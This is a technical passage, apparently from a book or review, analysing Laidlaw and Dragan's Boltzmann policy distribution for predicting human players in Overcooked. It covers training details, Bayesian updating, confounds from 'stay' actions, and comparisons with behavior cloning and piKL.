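PPO often includes a bonus for randomizing between actions. Laidlaw and Dragan set this bonus to zero for the BPD, so the reward for variety comes from the discriminator. To train a Boltzmann-rational policy, they use PPO without a discriminator and set the bonus to 0.1, the value of 1/β. The two human models therefore come from similar code, but training rewards randomness in each action for the Boltzmann-rational model and variety between whole policies for the BPD.

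The procedure uses simulated play and no recordings of people. The paper lists 500 rounds, or 50 million timesteps, which is roughly 87 days of continuous play at about a minute per 400-step game. The published command sets 2,000 rounds, although later commands in the same instructions load a network saved after 500.

### Settings that mattered

The simplest way to feed z into the network is to append it to the description of the state, but Laidlaw and Dragan found that this made training slow and unstable. They instead used an attention mechanism, which lets the network use different parts of z in different states. From its internal description of the state, the network computes ten sets of weights over the entries of z, with each set adding up to 1. It passes on the ten weighted averages together with the state, so only ten numbers derived from z can influence the action in any one state.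 The weights have to favor some entries over others, because an even average of 1,000 standard normal numbers would be close to zero.

The main experiments used 1,000 latent numbers. AI partners trained on the distribution did worse with 100, and so did one of two methods for predicting human players. The other method, a sequence model trained on games simulated from the network, did just as well with 100. Laidlaw and Dragan say they are not sure why.

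They also report that the BPD needed larger batches than usual, because it is in effect an infinite population of policies. This makes sense if each policy plays only one game per round, since a single game gives little information about that policy's expected return. However, their table of settings lists the same batch size, 100,000 timesteps, for all the Overcooked training with PPO, so it doesn't show how much smaller the batch could have been for a single policy.

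Cooks who act at random rarely serve a soup, so early in training there is little reward to learn from. The standard remedy is to add temporary rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduce them to zero. Laidlaw and Dragan reduced them over 2.5 million timesteps for other policies and 20 million for the BPD, because learning a whole distribution is slower. They also gave these rewards to both cooks, whichever one had earned them, since otherwise one of the cooks in Forced Coordination could never receive any.

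The discriminator's input is a sequence of ten states with the action taken in each, rather than a whole policy. Longer sequences made training unstable because they made it too easy to tell the two distributions apart. Ten state-action pairs can show only part of the difference between two distributions over whole policies, so even a perfect discriminator will tend to underestimate the divergence. If q_θ differed from the base distribution equally and independently in 480 states, ten of those states would show about a fiftieth of the total. This makes the penalty for losing variety too weak compared with the reward for return, as though β were higher than its stated value. This effect follows from the objective, but Laidlaw and Dragan did not measure it.

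It is also unclear how such a short input conveys α. The appendix describes each action as "one-hot encoded", a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. Under an even Dirichlet distribution, a single action in a state is equally likely to be any of the six, whatever α is. Ten actions in ten different states would therefore carry no information about the base distribution's α. It could affect the score only if a state came up more than once. Laidlaw and Dragan's plotted policies for α = 0.2 and α = 1 look different, so information about α must reach the network somehow.

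### When the discriminator wins too easily

The method trains a network against a discriminator, as do generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images and are notoriously unstable. Laidlaw and Dragan say their method is prone to the same instability. Besides limiting the input to ten pairs, they lowered the optimizer's momentum to 0.5, a common fix for GANs, so that each update depends less on earlier ones. The sign of instability is that the discriminator classifies almost everything correctly while the policy network stops improving or swings back and forth.

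Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, because even after perfect training the discriminator should be able to tell the network's policies from those of the base distribution. An image GAN, by contrast, has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones. The network's target is the BPD, so a policy's score should be βJ(π) − log Z, which is higher for better policies. A soup served 100 timesteps into the game adds 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7.3 points, to the discounted return. With 1/β = 0.1 and no rescaling of rewards, a policy that always serves that soup should score about 73 higher than an otherwise equal policy that never does.

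A classifier can hardly learn a score as high as 73, because a score of 10 already means odds of 22,000 to 1 and going higher would hardly ever improve its classifications. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) describes the general problem, in which the classifier easily separates the samples but gets the log ratio wrong. Mescheder and colleagues reduce it by comparing the network's output with a simple distribution fitted to that output, rather than with a fixed, distant one. Laidlaw and Dragan do not report trying this.

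Applying the discriminator to whole policies also raises a mathematical problem, because the derivation assumes that q_θ has a density over the policy space, and it does not. 1,000 latent numbers can generate at most a 1,000-dimensional surface, and in a space of 2,400 or more dimensions the base distribution gives any such surface a probability of zero. The exact divergence is therefore infinite for every θ. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves a related result: when two distributions both lie on low-dimensional surfaces, a perfect discriminator exists and is flat almost everywhere on them, so it gives the other network no direction in which to improve.

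The ten-pair limit avoids this, since the action probabilities in ten states amount to only 50 free numbers. *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Chakrabarti, 2017) used a similar idea for images. It trained one generator against many discriminators, each given a different low-dimensional projection of the data. None of the discriminators could reject the generated images perfectly, so they continued to provide useful gradients. The ten-pair limit may therefore make Laidlaw and Dragan's penalty usable, even though it also makes the penalty too weak.

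### When the return falls to almost nothing

Laidlaw and Dragan could not raise 1/β above 0.1 because the return collapsed. The collapse is easy to spot, since the simulated cooks stop serving soup, but that alone doesn't reveal its cause. The exact BPD may favor cooks who wander about, as it did with the commuter at 20 junctions, or it may favor competent cooks whom the training failed to find.

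The objective offers a test in principle. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}[\beta J(\pi)] - D(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \log Z - D(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{BPD}})$$

so a higher value on the left always means a better approximation. A network that has fallen back to the base distribution scores about zero. If another run at the same temperature scores higher while still making soup, the first run failed. If no run does, the model itself probably predicts wandering, and the remedy is a higher β. In practice the comparison is only as good as the discriminator's estimate of the divergence.

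### When the network leaves out some kinds of people

A network could also generate good, varied policies and still miss a large part of the BPD. Suppose half the BPD consists of cooks who circulate clockwise in Coordination Ring and the other half of cooks who circulate counterclockwise. If the network reproduces the clockwise half perfectly and never generates the other, its density is twice the correct value for every policy it generates, so the divergence D(q_θ ‖ p_BPD) is log 2, or 0.69. Leaving out a tenth of the BPD would give a divergence of only 0.11.

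Generating bad policies does much more harm. By the same arithmetic, if 1 percent of the generated policies miss that one soup, the average of βJ falls by 0.73, not counting any gain from extra variety. This is about as bad as leaving out half the population. The reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that this direction of the divergence penalizes a model only where the model places probability.

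The divergence in the opposite direction, D(p_BPD ‖ q_θ), would be infinite if the network left out either group. But computing it requires averaging over policies sampled from the BPD, and nobody has such samples before solving the problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the same obstacle in training language models to reason. Recordings of people could replace the samples, but fitting the network to them would be imitation learning, which the BPD is meant to avoid.

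*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for a finite set of options, an objective of this form has a single best solution, which gives some probability to every option that the base distribution allows. If a trained network leaves some policies out, then either it can't represent the exact BPD or training stopped short of it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a language model can't represent the exact solution, a heavy weight on reward pushes training toward a single correct answer. An Overcooked network with 1,000 latent numbers can't represent the exact BPD either, so the same risk applies.

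Omissions are hard to detect because the average return can be high despite them. They show up when a real person behaves in a way that no value of z reproduces. In the apple-picking grid, the trained network still produced both directions around the obstacle on both legs of the trip. In Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan took the smaller network, with 100 latent numbers, and searched directly for the values of z that best fit the recorded human play. Even these values predicted the play less accurately than the sequence model did. This suggests that the network had no close match for some real players, though a search that got stuck could give the same result.

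### Stein variational policy gradient

Liu and colleagues approximate a similar exponential distribution without a discriminator. Their method, Stein variational policy gradient, trains a fixed set of n policy networks side by side, with weights θ₁ to θₙ. In the notation used here, it moves each network in the direction

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\big(\beta J(\theta_j) + \log p_{\text{base}}(\theta_j)\big) + \nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\Big]$$

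where k is a measure of similarity that shrinks as two sets of weights move apart. The first term pulls the networks toward high return and shares what they learn with similar networks, while the second pushes them away from each other. Without the second term, they would all settle on local optima. Liu and colleagues trained 16 networks on simulated control tasks. On the harder version of a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the best network reached a return of 427, against 391 for the best of 16 trained independently, when both used the same basic policy-gradient method. When the temperature was too high, the networks repelled each other so strongly that they did not converge on good policies. When it was too low, they drifted so far apart that they behaved like independent runs. Roboticists still use this kind of update, for example in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success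 Signals* (2026). It avoids the instability of a discriminator, but it is less suited to modeling people. Liu and colleagues kept only the best network at the end, whereas a human model needs the whole population, including its mediocre members. Sixteen policies would cover few of the habits a new partner might have, while the latent vector gives an unlimited supply. The repulsion also acts on weights, and two networks with very different weights can choose exactly the same actions.

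## Updating the prediction as the person acts

After training, each latent vector z selects one policy. An observer can therefore ask which values of z fit a person's actions so far, without searching the whole space of policies. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over z:

$$p(z \mid h) \propto \mathcal{N}(z; 0, I_n)\,\prod_{i<t} f_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, z)$$

Here h is everything the observer saw before timestep t. The forecast for the next action is the average of f_θ(s_t, z) over this posterior. If z had two latent numbers, a computer could calculate this average on a fine grid of values. Laidlaw and Dragan use 1,000 for Overcooked, and a grid with only two values per number would have about 10³⁰¹ points, so they approximate the forecast in two ways, one of which skips the posterior.

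### Fitting a Gaussian to each latent number

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, in which every latent number has its own Gaussian, independent of the rest. The observer then has to find only a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each number, or 2,000 values in all. They come from maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_{\mu,\sigma}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \log f_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, z)\Big] - \sum_{j=1}^{n} D\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

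The first term favors values of z that make the observed actions likely. The second penalizes moving away from the prior, and is the sum over j of ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²). Before the person acts, the best fit is the prior, with every mean at 0 and every standard deviation at 1. Each action adds a term to the first sum, so the evidence gradually outweighs the penalty. Maximizing the expression brings the Gaussians as close as possible to the true posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

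Laidlaw and Dragan do this by gradient descent, estimating the first term from random draws of z. One more action rarely changes the posterior much, so at each timestep they start from the previous timestep's μ and σ and find that a single gradient step is enough. Starting afresh each time would take a lot of computation over a game of about 1,200 timesteps. They still describe the method as slow. The sum covers every past action, and the forecast itself requires more random draws.

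Independent Gaussians also can't represent every posterior. Suppose a cook uses the left-hand pot whenever two of the latent numbers have the same sign. After the cook has used that pot several times, two clusters remain plausible, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. The Gaussians can't cover both clusters without also covering the mixed signs that the evidence makes unlikely, so the fit tends to settle on one cluster. If the sign of the first number alone decides where the cook waits for the soup, the correct forecast is still even odds between the two waiting places, but the fitted forecast will be nearly certain of one.

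### Learning to forecast from simulated games

The other method predicts actions directly, without computing a posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan draw 50,000 latent vectors, play one game with each resulting policy, and train a second network to predict every action in these games from what came before it. They try both a transformer, which can use any earlier part of the game, and an LSTM, which carries a running summary forward. At each timestep the network receives the previous state, the previous action and the current state. The previous state helps it connect the previous action with the situation in which the cook took it.

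The commuter with two routes shows why this works. With α = 1 and a total penalty of 2 for always taking route A, about 17,200 of 50,000 simulated commuters would take A on the first morning, and around 9,300 of those, or 54 percent, would take it again on the second. Bayesian updating gave the same forecast. Counting what simulated people with the same history do next estimates the integral over policies without writing it out explicitly.

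Two games of Overcooked rarely share a long history, so counting which actions followed the same history doesn't work, and the network has to generalize from similar games. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to each action that occurs. With unlimited data, the network with the lowest cross-entropy would output the exact Bayesian forecast, even when the posterior has several clusters.

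Nearly all the computation happens before the person starts acting. Training takes four passes through the games in batches of 40, or 5,000 updates, and each forecast then needs only a run through the network. Changing the kitchen, reward function, β or α requires new policies, new games and new training. The mean-field method also needs a new policy network in these cases, but it can use that network directly. It also produces an explicit estimate of z, which an observer could use to inspect the inferred policy in states the person has not visited, whereas the sequence model produces only forecasts. The sequence model's training games also include few examples of unusual habits, since a habit found in 1 policy in 10,000 would appear in about five of the 50,000 games.

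### Which way around the obstacle?

The apple-picking grid from the previous section has only two latent numbers, so the updating is easy to see. The number z₂ controls the direction around the obstacle on the way to the tree, and z₁ controls the direction on the way back.

Before the person moves, the posterior is the same round cloud as the prior, and the person could go either way. Laidlaw and Dragan plot the posterior again after two and six actions. It narrows quickly, and the forecast shifts toward the direction the person took, while the forecast under Boltzmann rationality stays the same throughout.

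The posterior can stay spread out even after many observations. Suppose the person goes right exactly when z₂ is positive. One trip to the right then rules out the negative half of the z₂ values, raising the mean of z₂ from 0 to 0.8 and reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. More trips to the right change nothing, because every remaining value of z₂ already predicts them. Trips to the right also reveal nothing about the way back, which depends on z₁. This independence agrees with the exact BPD if both ways around are equally long, because expected return then gives no reason to link the two choices.

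### Why the model did well even with random walkers

Laidlaw and Dragan next generated simulated people for this grid. Each has a usual direction for the way to the tree and one for the way back, and a "consistency" between 0.5 and 1 that sets how often they follow these directions. At 1 they always do, and at 0.5 they choose at random on every trip. The BPD predicted the most consistent people especially well. It also had a lower cross-entropy than Boltzmann rationality for people who chose at random, even though their past directions carry no information about the next one.

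Choosing a direction is only a small part of each trip. Once the simulated people have picked a side, they walk straight to the tree or the basket. At every step, Boltzmann rationality assigns some chance to their turning back. The BPD does too at first, but its estimate of that chance falls as they keep walking straight.

As a made-up example, suppose each leg has eight steps and only one involves a real choice. If that choice is random between two directions, no model can predict it with an average cross-entropy below ln 2, or 0.69. If Boltzmann rationality gives each of the other seven steps a probability of 90 percent, those steps add 0.74, more than the choice itself. They add almost nothing under a model that has learned to expect them.

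Learning which direction the person usually takes improves the prediction further, and the gain grows with the person's consistency. For someone who goes that way 75 percent of the time, the lowest possible cross-entropy at the choice falls from 0.69 to 0.56. It falls to 0.33 at 90 percent and to zero at 100 percent.

So the result at 0.5 doesn't show the benefit of remembering habits. The BPD learned only that the random walkers make few mistakes, and an observer could also learn this by treating β in Boltzmann rationality as unknown and updating it. If both ways around are equally long, a high β still gives each direction even odds but makes turning back very unlikely. Laidlaw and Dragan compare the BPD only with a fixed β. The results for consistent people are better evidence for modeling whole policies, though these simulated people have the kind of stable habit that the model assumes.

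### The puzzle of the 100 latent numbers

When z had only 100 latent numbers, the transformer predicted real Overcooked players better than the best values of z that Laidlaw and Dragan could find. They suggest that the transformer may simply be good at predicting behavior unlike its training data.

The result is stranger than it may seem. Multiplying together the exact Bayesian forecasts for all the actions in a game gives the average probability of those actions over all values of z, weighted by the prior. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes:

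$$\int \mathcal{N}(z; 0, I_n) \prod_{t} f_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)\, dz \;\le\; \max_z \prod_{t} f_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

Over a whole game, exact updating therefore can't predict better than the best z chosen in hindsight. A transformer that does predict better must do more than compute the posterior forecast faster.

The search for z may have stopped at a poor local maximum, since there can be many in 100 dimensions. The comparison also depends on whether each player got a separate z, which Laidlaw and Dragan do not specify. A single z for several players could easily do worse than a forecast that adapts to each of them.

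If the search was sound, the transformer must depart from exact updating in a way that helps with real people. For example, a player might combine one simulated cook's way of fetching onions with another's way of serving soup, although no z produces both. A network trained on many separate games could pick up each habit separately. Its accuracy would then come partly from how transformers generalize, so it would be weaker evidence that people choose policies as the BPD assumes. Simulated games could help decide between these explanations, because the z behind each game is known. If the search can't find a z that fits at least as well as the known one, it isn't reliable enough for real players.

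### When the person changes during the game

Both methods assume the person keeps the same policy for the whole episode. The policy can respond to anything in the current state, including the partner's position, but not to what the person has learned since the game began. A new player may discover a shorter way to the serving counter, and a tired one may start making mistakes. Someone whose partner always fetches the dishes may stop fetching them. In each case, the early actions are evidence about a policy the person no longer follows.

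Strong evidence for an old habit makes the BPD slow to adapt to a new one. Suppose the commuter takes route A for 20 mornings, discovers that B is shorter, and takes B from then on. With α = 1 and a total penalty of 2, the BPD gives A 95 percent at the switch. After five mornings on B it still gives A 76 percent, and the forecast for A takes 20 mornings to fall below half. Boltzmann rationality does not update, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it gives B 55 percent every day, so it would predict better throughout this period.

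A simple remedy is to discount old evidence. If each morning's evidence loses a fifth of its weight every day, the forecast for A falls below half after three mornings on B instead of 20. The drawback is that forecasts for consistent people become less confident, with A given a probability of only 82 percent after the first 20 mornings. For the sequence model, a designer could let z drift during the simulated games, so that the network learns how much weight to give old actions. Laidlaw and Dragan do neither. Their games last only about three minutes, so players have little time to tire, though they may have enough time to learn a kitchen.

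### Do past choices cause later ones?

Economists face a similar problem when they ask why people who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. In the first, "spurious state dependence", people may differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, and a past spell of unemployment is only a sign of who was at risk all along. In the second, "true state dependence", the experience itself changes what happens later, for example because someone out of work loses skills.

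Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. On each trial a person draws a ball from their own urn, and red means that the event happens. If red stands for taking route A, his four schemes describe four kinds of commuter:

| Urns at the start | After each draw | The commuter's choice of route A |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | The ball goes back | Independent from day to day, as in Boltzmann rationality |
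| Different for each person | The ball goes back | A fixed personal tendency, as in the BPD |
| The same for everyone | A red draw adds red balls | A habit that grows with use |
| The same for everyone | Random balls replace some of the old ones, whatever the draw | A tendency that drifts for other reasons |

Past choices help predict later ones in every scheme but the first. The other three can be hard to tell apart, and a small change to the third makes it impossible to distinguish from the second by observation alone. With this change, each draw adds one ball of the color drawn, and every urn starts with the equivalent of α balls of each color. After k red balls in n draws, the chance of red is (α + k)/(2α + n). This is also the forecast for a person with a fixed tendency drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, before any reward is considered. The two accounts give every sequence of choices,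 of any length, the same probability. Observation alone can't settle the question for the full BPD either, because its forecasts could equally describe a person whose choices actually change their later tendencies.

Data can contradict the assumption that a person has a fixed policy. In *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, de Paula and Tamer (2026) analyze people who have a stable probability of choosing an option in each situation and choose afresh each time. They point out that the model is testable because it combines several assumptions: the probabilities stay the same, past choices don't affect later ones, and the remaining randomness is independent over time. Together, these imply that the order of choices made in the same situation shouldn't matter. Five choices of route A followed by five of route B should be as common as the same ten choices in any other order. If cooks'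 errors cluster late in the game, the cooks don't have fixed policies, but the clustering alone doesn't show whether they changed because of their own earlier choices or for some other reason.

Confusing the two explanations can cause large errors. Heckman studied the employment of married women in a long-running American survey. Among those aged 45 to 59 in 1968, roughly 80 percent worked in either all or none of the three years he examined. His estimate of the effect of recent work on current work was about ten times as large when he ignored unmeasured differences between the women as when he allowed for them. In more recent American data on 5,097 people, *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) found a smaller distortion of about a factor of two. The BPD risks the opposite error. It attributes all repetition to differences between people, so if habits strengthen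 with repetition, it will exaggerate how different people were at the start.

Heckman's results also cast doubt on permanent differences. The unmeasured influences on older women's employment had a correlation of about 0.92 between consecutive years and 0.85 across two years, which fits a drifting tendency better than a fixed one. He warns that his analysis relies on an assumption he can't test, that past choices do not change these influences. Employment over several years is very different from a few minutes of play in a kitchen game, but the same check is possible in any game where players return to the same states.

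With long records of each person, an observer can make that check by comparing how someone acts in the same state early and late. But finding out whether past choices cause later ones requires changing a choice from outside. In Overcooked, an experimenter could block the usual counter of randomly chosen players for part of the game, then open it again. Players with fixed policies would go straight back to it. If the blocked players used their usual counter less than the other players did from then on, the interruption must have changed their habit. The London Underground strike was a natural experiment of this kind, and some commuters never went back to their old route.

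## Testing the predictions on human players

Laidlaw and Dragan programmed the simulated people in the apple-picking grid to have fixed habits. To test the predictions on real people, they used the games of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues had recorded. Nobody knows what policies the players in these games followed, or whether any of them kept to a single policy for a whole game.

### The Overcooked test

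The test covers all three layouts, and the games last about three minutes. At each timestep, a model receives the game so far and assigns a probability to each of the player's six possible actions. The main score is cross-entropy, where lower is better. A model that gives all six actions equal probability scores ln 6, or about 1.79. Laidlaw and Dragan also measured accuracy, the share of timesteps at which the player took the action the model gave the highest probability.

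The recordings come from the older version of the game, in which a full pot starts cooking by itself, so Laidlaw and Dragan inserted the "interact" actions that the newer version requires.

They compared the BPD with three other models. The first was behavior cloning, which trains a network by supervised learning to reproduce recorded human actions. The network was small, with two hidden layers, and was trained on a separate set of games played by human pairs. The second was a policy trained by self-play to score as many points as possible with a copy of itself, and the third was a Boltzmann-rational policy. They tested the BPD with both ways of updating, fitting a Gaussian to each latent number and training a transformer on simulated games.

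On all three layouts, the self-play policy and Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing. The BPD with the transformer predicted them nearly as well as behavior cloning did. It did worse with the less flexible Gaussians, as Laidlaw and Dragan expected. They show the scores in charts but don't give the numbers in the text.

The paper also shows how the forecasts change during a game, using one example from each of the three layouts. In each example, a player returns to the same state several times and repeatedly takes the same suboptimal action. The BPD's forecast shifts toward that action, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting a different one. These three states were selected as examples, so they don't show how common such habits are.

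The BPD came close to behavior cloning in predicting people, but the cloned policy was a fairly modest version of imitation learning. Laidlaw and Dragan describe cloning as a method that needs vast amounts of human data, while the BPD needed none before the game began. Yet the cloned policy had less than 48 minutes of play per layout to learn from, because there were only 16 three-minute games and some were kept back for testing. It would probably have improved with more recordings. Laidlaw and Dragan also decided when to stop training it by checking how well two cloned cooks played together, which may not be the point at which it predicted people best. It also had no memory, so it made the same forecast for every player in a given state.

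### Most of the recorded actions are "stay"

With 1,200 timesteps in three minutes, each lasts 0.15 seconds. People can't make a useful move that often, so most of their recorded actions are "stay", which does nothing. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, put the share at around 55 percent and attribute it to the game's speed.

This can make cross-entropy a misleading measure. Suppose a player chooses "stay" 55 percent of the time and each of the other five actions 9 percent of the time. Compare three forecasters. The first gives every action the same probability. The second always gives each action the probability that matches the player's overall frequencies. The third gives "stay" a probability of only 2 percent, but whenever the player takes another action, it gives that action 90 percent.

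| Forecaster | Cross-entropy, all actions | Cross-entropy without "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every action | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Knows only how often people stay | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Knows the moves but expects no pauses | 2.20 | 0.09 |

When all actions are counted, a forecaster who understands the player's plan does worse than random guessing. A forecaster who knows only how often the player pauses does best, and also reaches 55 percent accuracy by ranking "stay" as the most likely action every time.

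Self-play and Boltzmann rationality tend to predict few pauses, since standing still usually wastes time. Yang and colleagues trained a self-play policy on Overcooked that never waited. They also fitted simple simulated cooks to recordings of real players. A cook that stood still half the time had a cross-entropy of 1.62. Another, which they fitted to earn as much reward as people do, stood still only 4 percent of the time and was a much worse model of people, with a cross-entropy of 3.19.

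Laidlaw and Dragan recalculated the scores without "stay". They dropped every timestep at which the player stayed and removed "stay" from each forecast, leaving five actions. Boltzmann rationality then predicted people better, so it failed in the main test partly because it underpredicted pauses. The BPD and behavior cloning still did better than Boltzmann rationality. The BPD's cross-entropy remained similar to that of behavior cloning, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

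Two models can have similar cross-entropy but different accuracy if one is more cautious. Suppose a model gives the player's action a probability of 60 percent at seven timesteps out of ten, and 10 percent at the other three. Its accuracy is 70 percent and its cross-entropy is 1.05. A second model gives the player's action 45 percent at six timesteps and 25 percent at the other four, where it ranks another action first. Its accuracy is 60 percent, but its cross-entropy is 1.03 because it is less confident when it is wrong. The BPD averages over many policies, so such caution would not be surprising, though Laidlaw and Dragan don't say this is the cause.

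Removing "stay" also has a drawback, because the new score doesn't measure how well a model predicts *when* a player will act. An AI partner in a narrow kitchen may need to predict whether the person in front of it is about to move. Some pauses are deliberate, as when one cook lets the other pass. A model of a partner should therefore do reasonably well on both scores.

### A model that knows nothing about soup

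A model with no information about the reward showed the problem most clearly. Laidlaw and Dragan drew thousands of policies from the base distribution alone, simulated a game with each, and trained a transformer on the results in the same way as for the BPD. Most of these policies would have been unable to make soup. Over all actions, the transformer still rivaled both behavior cloning and the BPD in cross-entropy and accuracy, but it predicted poorly when "stay" actions were excluded.

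Laidlaw and Dragan found that the network mostly predicted "stay", but they don't explain how it learned to. The base distribution is probably the reason. At α = 0.2, its policies usually take the same action every time they reach a given state, so a cook whose policy takes "stay" will stand there until the partner or the soup changes the state. Games between such cooks must contain many long pauses, so a network trained on them can learn that a cook who is standing still will probably keep standing still, which is also true of people, though for different reasons.

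The BPD uses the same base distribution and the same kind of transformer, so part of its success over all actions probably has the same source. The comparison without "stay" is therefore better evidence that knowing the reward, meaning what the players are trying to achieve, helps predict where they will go next.

The pauses also complicate the comparison of α = 0.2 with α = 1. Laidlaw and Dragan take the better predictions at 0.2 as support for their assumption that people are consistent, but a low α also makes a model quick to expect another pause. Ignoring the reward, if a cook has stayed once in some state, the Dirichlet distribution gives "stay" a 55 percent chance there next time at α = 0.2, and 29 percent at α = 1. After three pauses, the chances are 76 and 44 percent. A player who can't press keys fast enough will look consistent in this sense without having any cooking habits. Repeating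 the comparison on moves alone would separate the effect of slow key presses from that of cooking habits.

### Comparing what the models know

The models in the test differ in more than one way at a time. Laidlaw and Dragan added several others to find out what makes a model predict well:

| Model | Recordings of other players | Knows the reward | Updates during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Yes | No | No |
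| Generative adversarial imitation learning | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play | No | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann rationality | No | Yes | No |
| Transformer trained on random policies | No | No | Yes |
| Online behavior cloning | No | No | Yes |
| BPD | No | Yes | Yes |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network cannot reliably distinguish its behavior from recordings of people. Laidlaw and Dragan tried it because it might be more robust than ordinary cloning, but it performed about as well or slightly worse. They also tried a cloned policy that learned from the raw state description. It did slightly worse than the main cloned policy, which used features of the kitchen that Carroll and colleagues had designed by hand.

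Online behavior cloning is the closest rival to the BPD in the data it uses, since neither needs earlier recordings. It starts each game with an untrained network and adjusts it after every timestep to fit what the player has just done. It generally predicted less well than the BPD or ordinary cloning, especially from raw descriptions of the state. This isn't surprising, because the network has to learn both that people carry onions to pots and which pot this player prefers from a single game. The BPD's simulated cooks can already make soup, so the BPD only has to infer which kind of cook the player is from their actions.

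No model in the table both trains on recordings of other people and adapts to the current player. A cloned network with memory would do both, and it would be a stronger baseline than the cloned policy in the main test. Memory gives the BPD's transformer an advantage even when the player has no lasting habits. The transformer receives the player's previous action, which can help predict the next one if the player is partway through a pause, while the cloned policy receives only the current state.

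The test therefore leaves some doubt about how much the BPD learns about the individual player. One check would be to score predictions for a player's first visit to a state separately from those for later visits. If the BPD learns a player's habits, its lead over a model without memory should grow with each return. Another check would be to give the transformer the first two minutes of someone else's game and use it to predict this player's third minute. If its predictions got no worse, it would have learned only how people play in general. Both checks need only the existing recordings.

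### Starting from a policy that plays well

The BPD assumes a reward instead of using human data. When some recordings of people are available, a modeler can use both the recordings and an assumed reward. Yang and colleagues do this by changing the starting point of behavior cloning. A new network usually starts with random weights and spreads probability over many actions. With little data, training can't move it far from that starting point, so the modeler in effect begins by assuming that people act at random. Yang and colleagues assume instead that people are closer to optimal than to random.

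Yang and colleagues first train a policy by self-play until it plays well, then copy its weights into the human model and continue training on recordings of people. They call this an optimal behavior prior. Self-play already trains the network to use pots and onions, so the recordings are needed only to capture how people differ from a very good player. In one variant, they freeze every layer except the last, so the human data can change only how the network maps its internal representation of the kitchen to actions.

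The goal was a model that would work in kitchens for which it had no human recordings. The small kitchens used had about 10¹³ possible arrangements, and the data came from one game in each of 40 arrangements. The players were simulated, using a cook that waits about half the time and otherwise takes the next step of its plan. Each model then had to predict this cook's actions in five other kitchens.

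Ordinary cloning scored a cross-entropy of 1.60. Starting from the optimal policy made this slightly worse, at 1.70, and freezing the layers brought it back to 1.61, so the new method did not improve on ordinary cloning by this measure. But when Yang and colleagues had each model play with a copy of itself, the ordinary clones began well enough, then got stuck and never delivered a soup in any of the five kitchens. The models that started from the optimal policy delivered soups and came much closer to the simulated cook's score.

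The pauses again explained the result. Ordinary cloning had learned to give waiting too high a probability, because that was the easiest way to lower its average error. On the timesteps when the cook waited, cloning had an even lower cross-entropy than the cook's own probabilities would have given, but it predicted the other timesteps poorly. Yang and colleagues conclude that two models of humans can predict equally well by this measure and still behave completely differently. They suggest also checking whether a model earns a similar reward to people, though they note that a model could pass this check just by memorizing its training data.

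The BPD doesn't have the same weakness, since its training rewards policies that make soup. But the finding is a reason to interpret cautiously the BPD's near tie with behavior cloning on cross-entropy.

Yang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated cooks, so they haven't yet shown that it helps predict real players. The method also doesn't account for persistent errors. The finished model is a single policy for everybody and has no memory, and the simulated cook's pauses were designed to be independent of each other. If half of all players always use the left-hand pot and half always use the right-hand one, the model will give each pot a 50% chance, even after a player has used the same pot many times. Unlike the BPD, though, the method offers a way to learn in advance about errors that most people share.

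### Planning around a cloned policy

Another way to combine reward with human data is to leave the cloned policy unchanged and add planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* because cloned policies often play worse than the strong players they imitate. A network can learn which moves experts like without learning to look ahead as experts do.

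Their approach, known as piKL, assumes that a player chooses actions with a high expected return but also stays close to a typical human policy. Let τ(a) be the probability that the cloned policy gives to action a in the present state, and let Q(a) be the expected return after taking it. The player's policy π maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how much it costs to depart from the cloned policy. The solution is

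$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

When λ is very large, piKL follows the cloned policy, and when λ is very small, it chooses the best action. If τ gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to a Boltzmann choice between actions, so piKL is Boltzmann rationality with human data as its starting point.

Like piKL, the BPD multiplies a starting distribution by the exponential of a value, but it weights whole policies. For a fixed λ, piKL weights the actions available in one state and produces a single policy for everyone, so its errors are independent.

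In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues estimate Q with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations one at a time and spends more time on promising ones. The search gives priority to moves that the cloned policy considers likely. A setting called c_puct controls how strong this priority is, and plays roughly the part of λ. (The search uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which Jacob and colleagues found made little difference in practice.)

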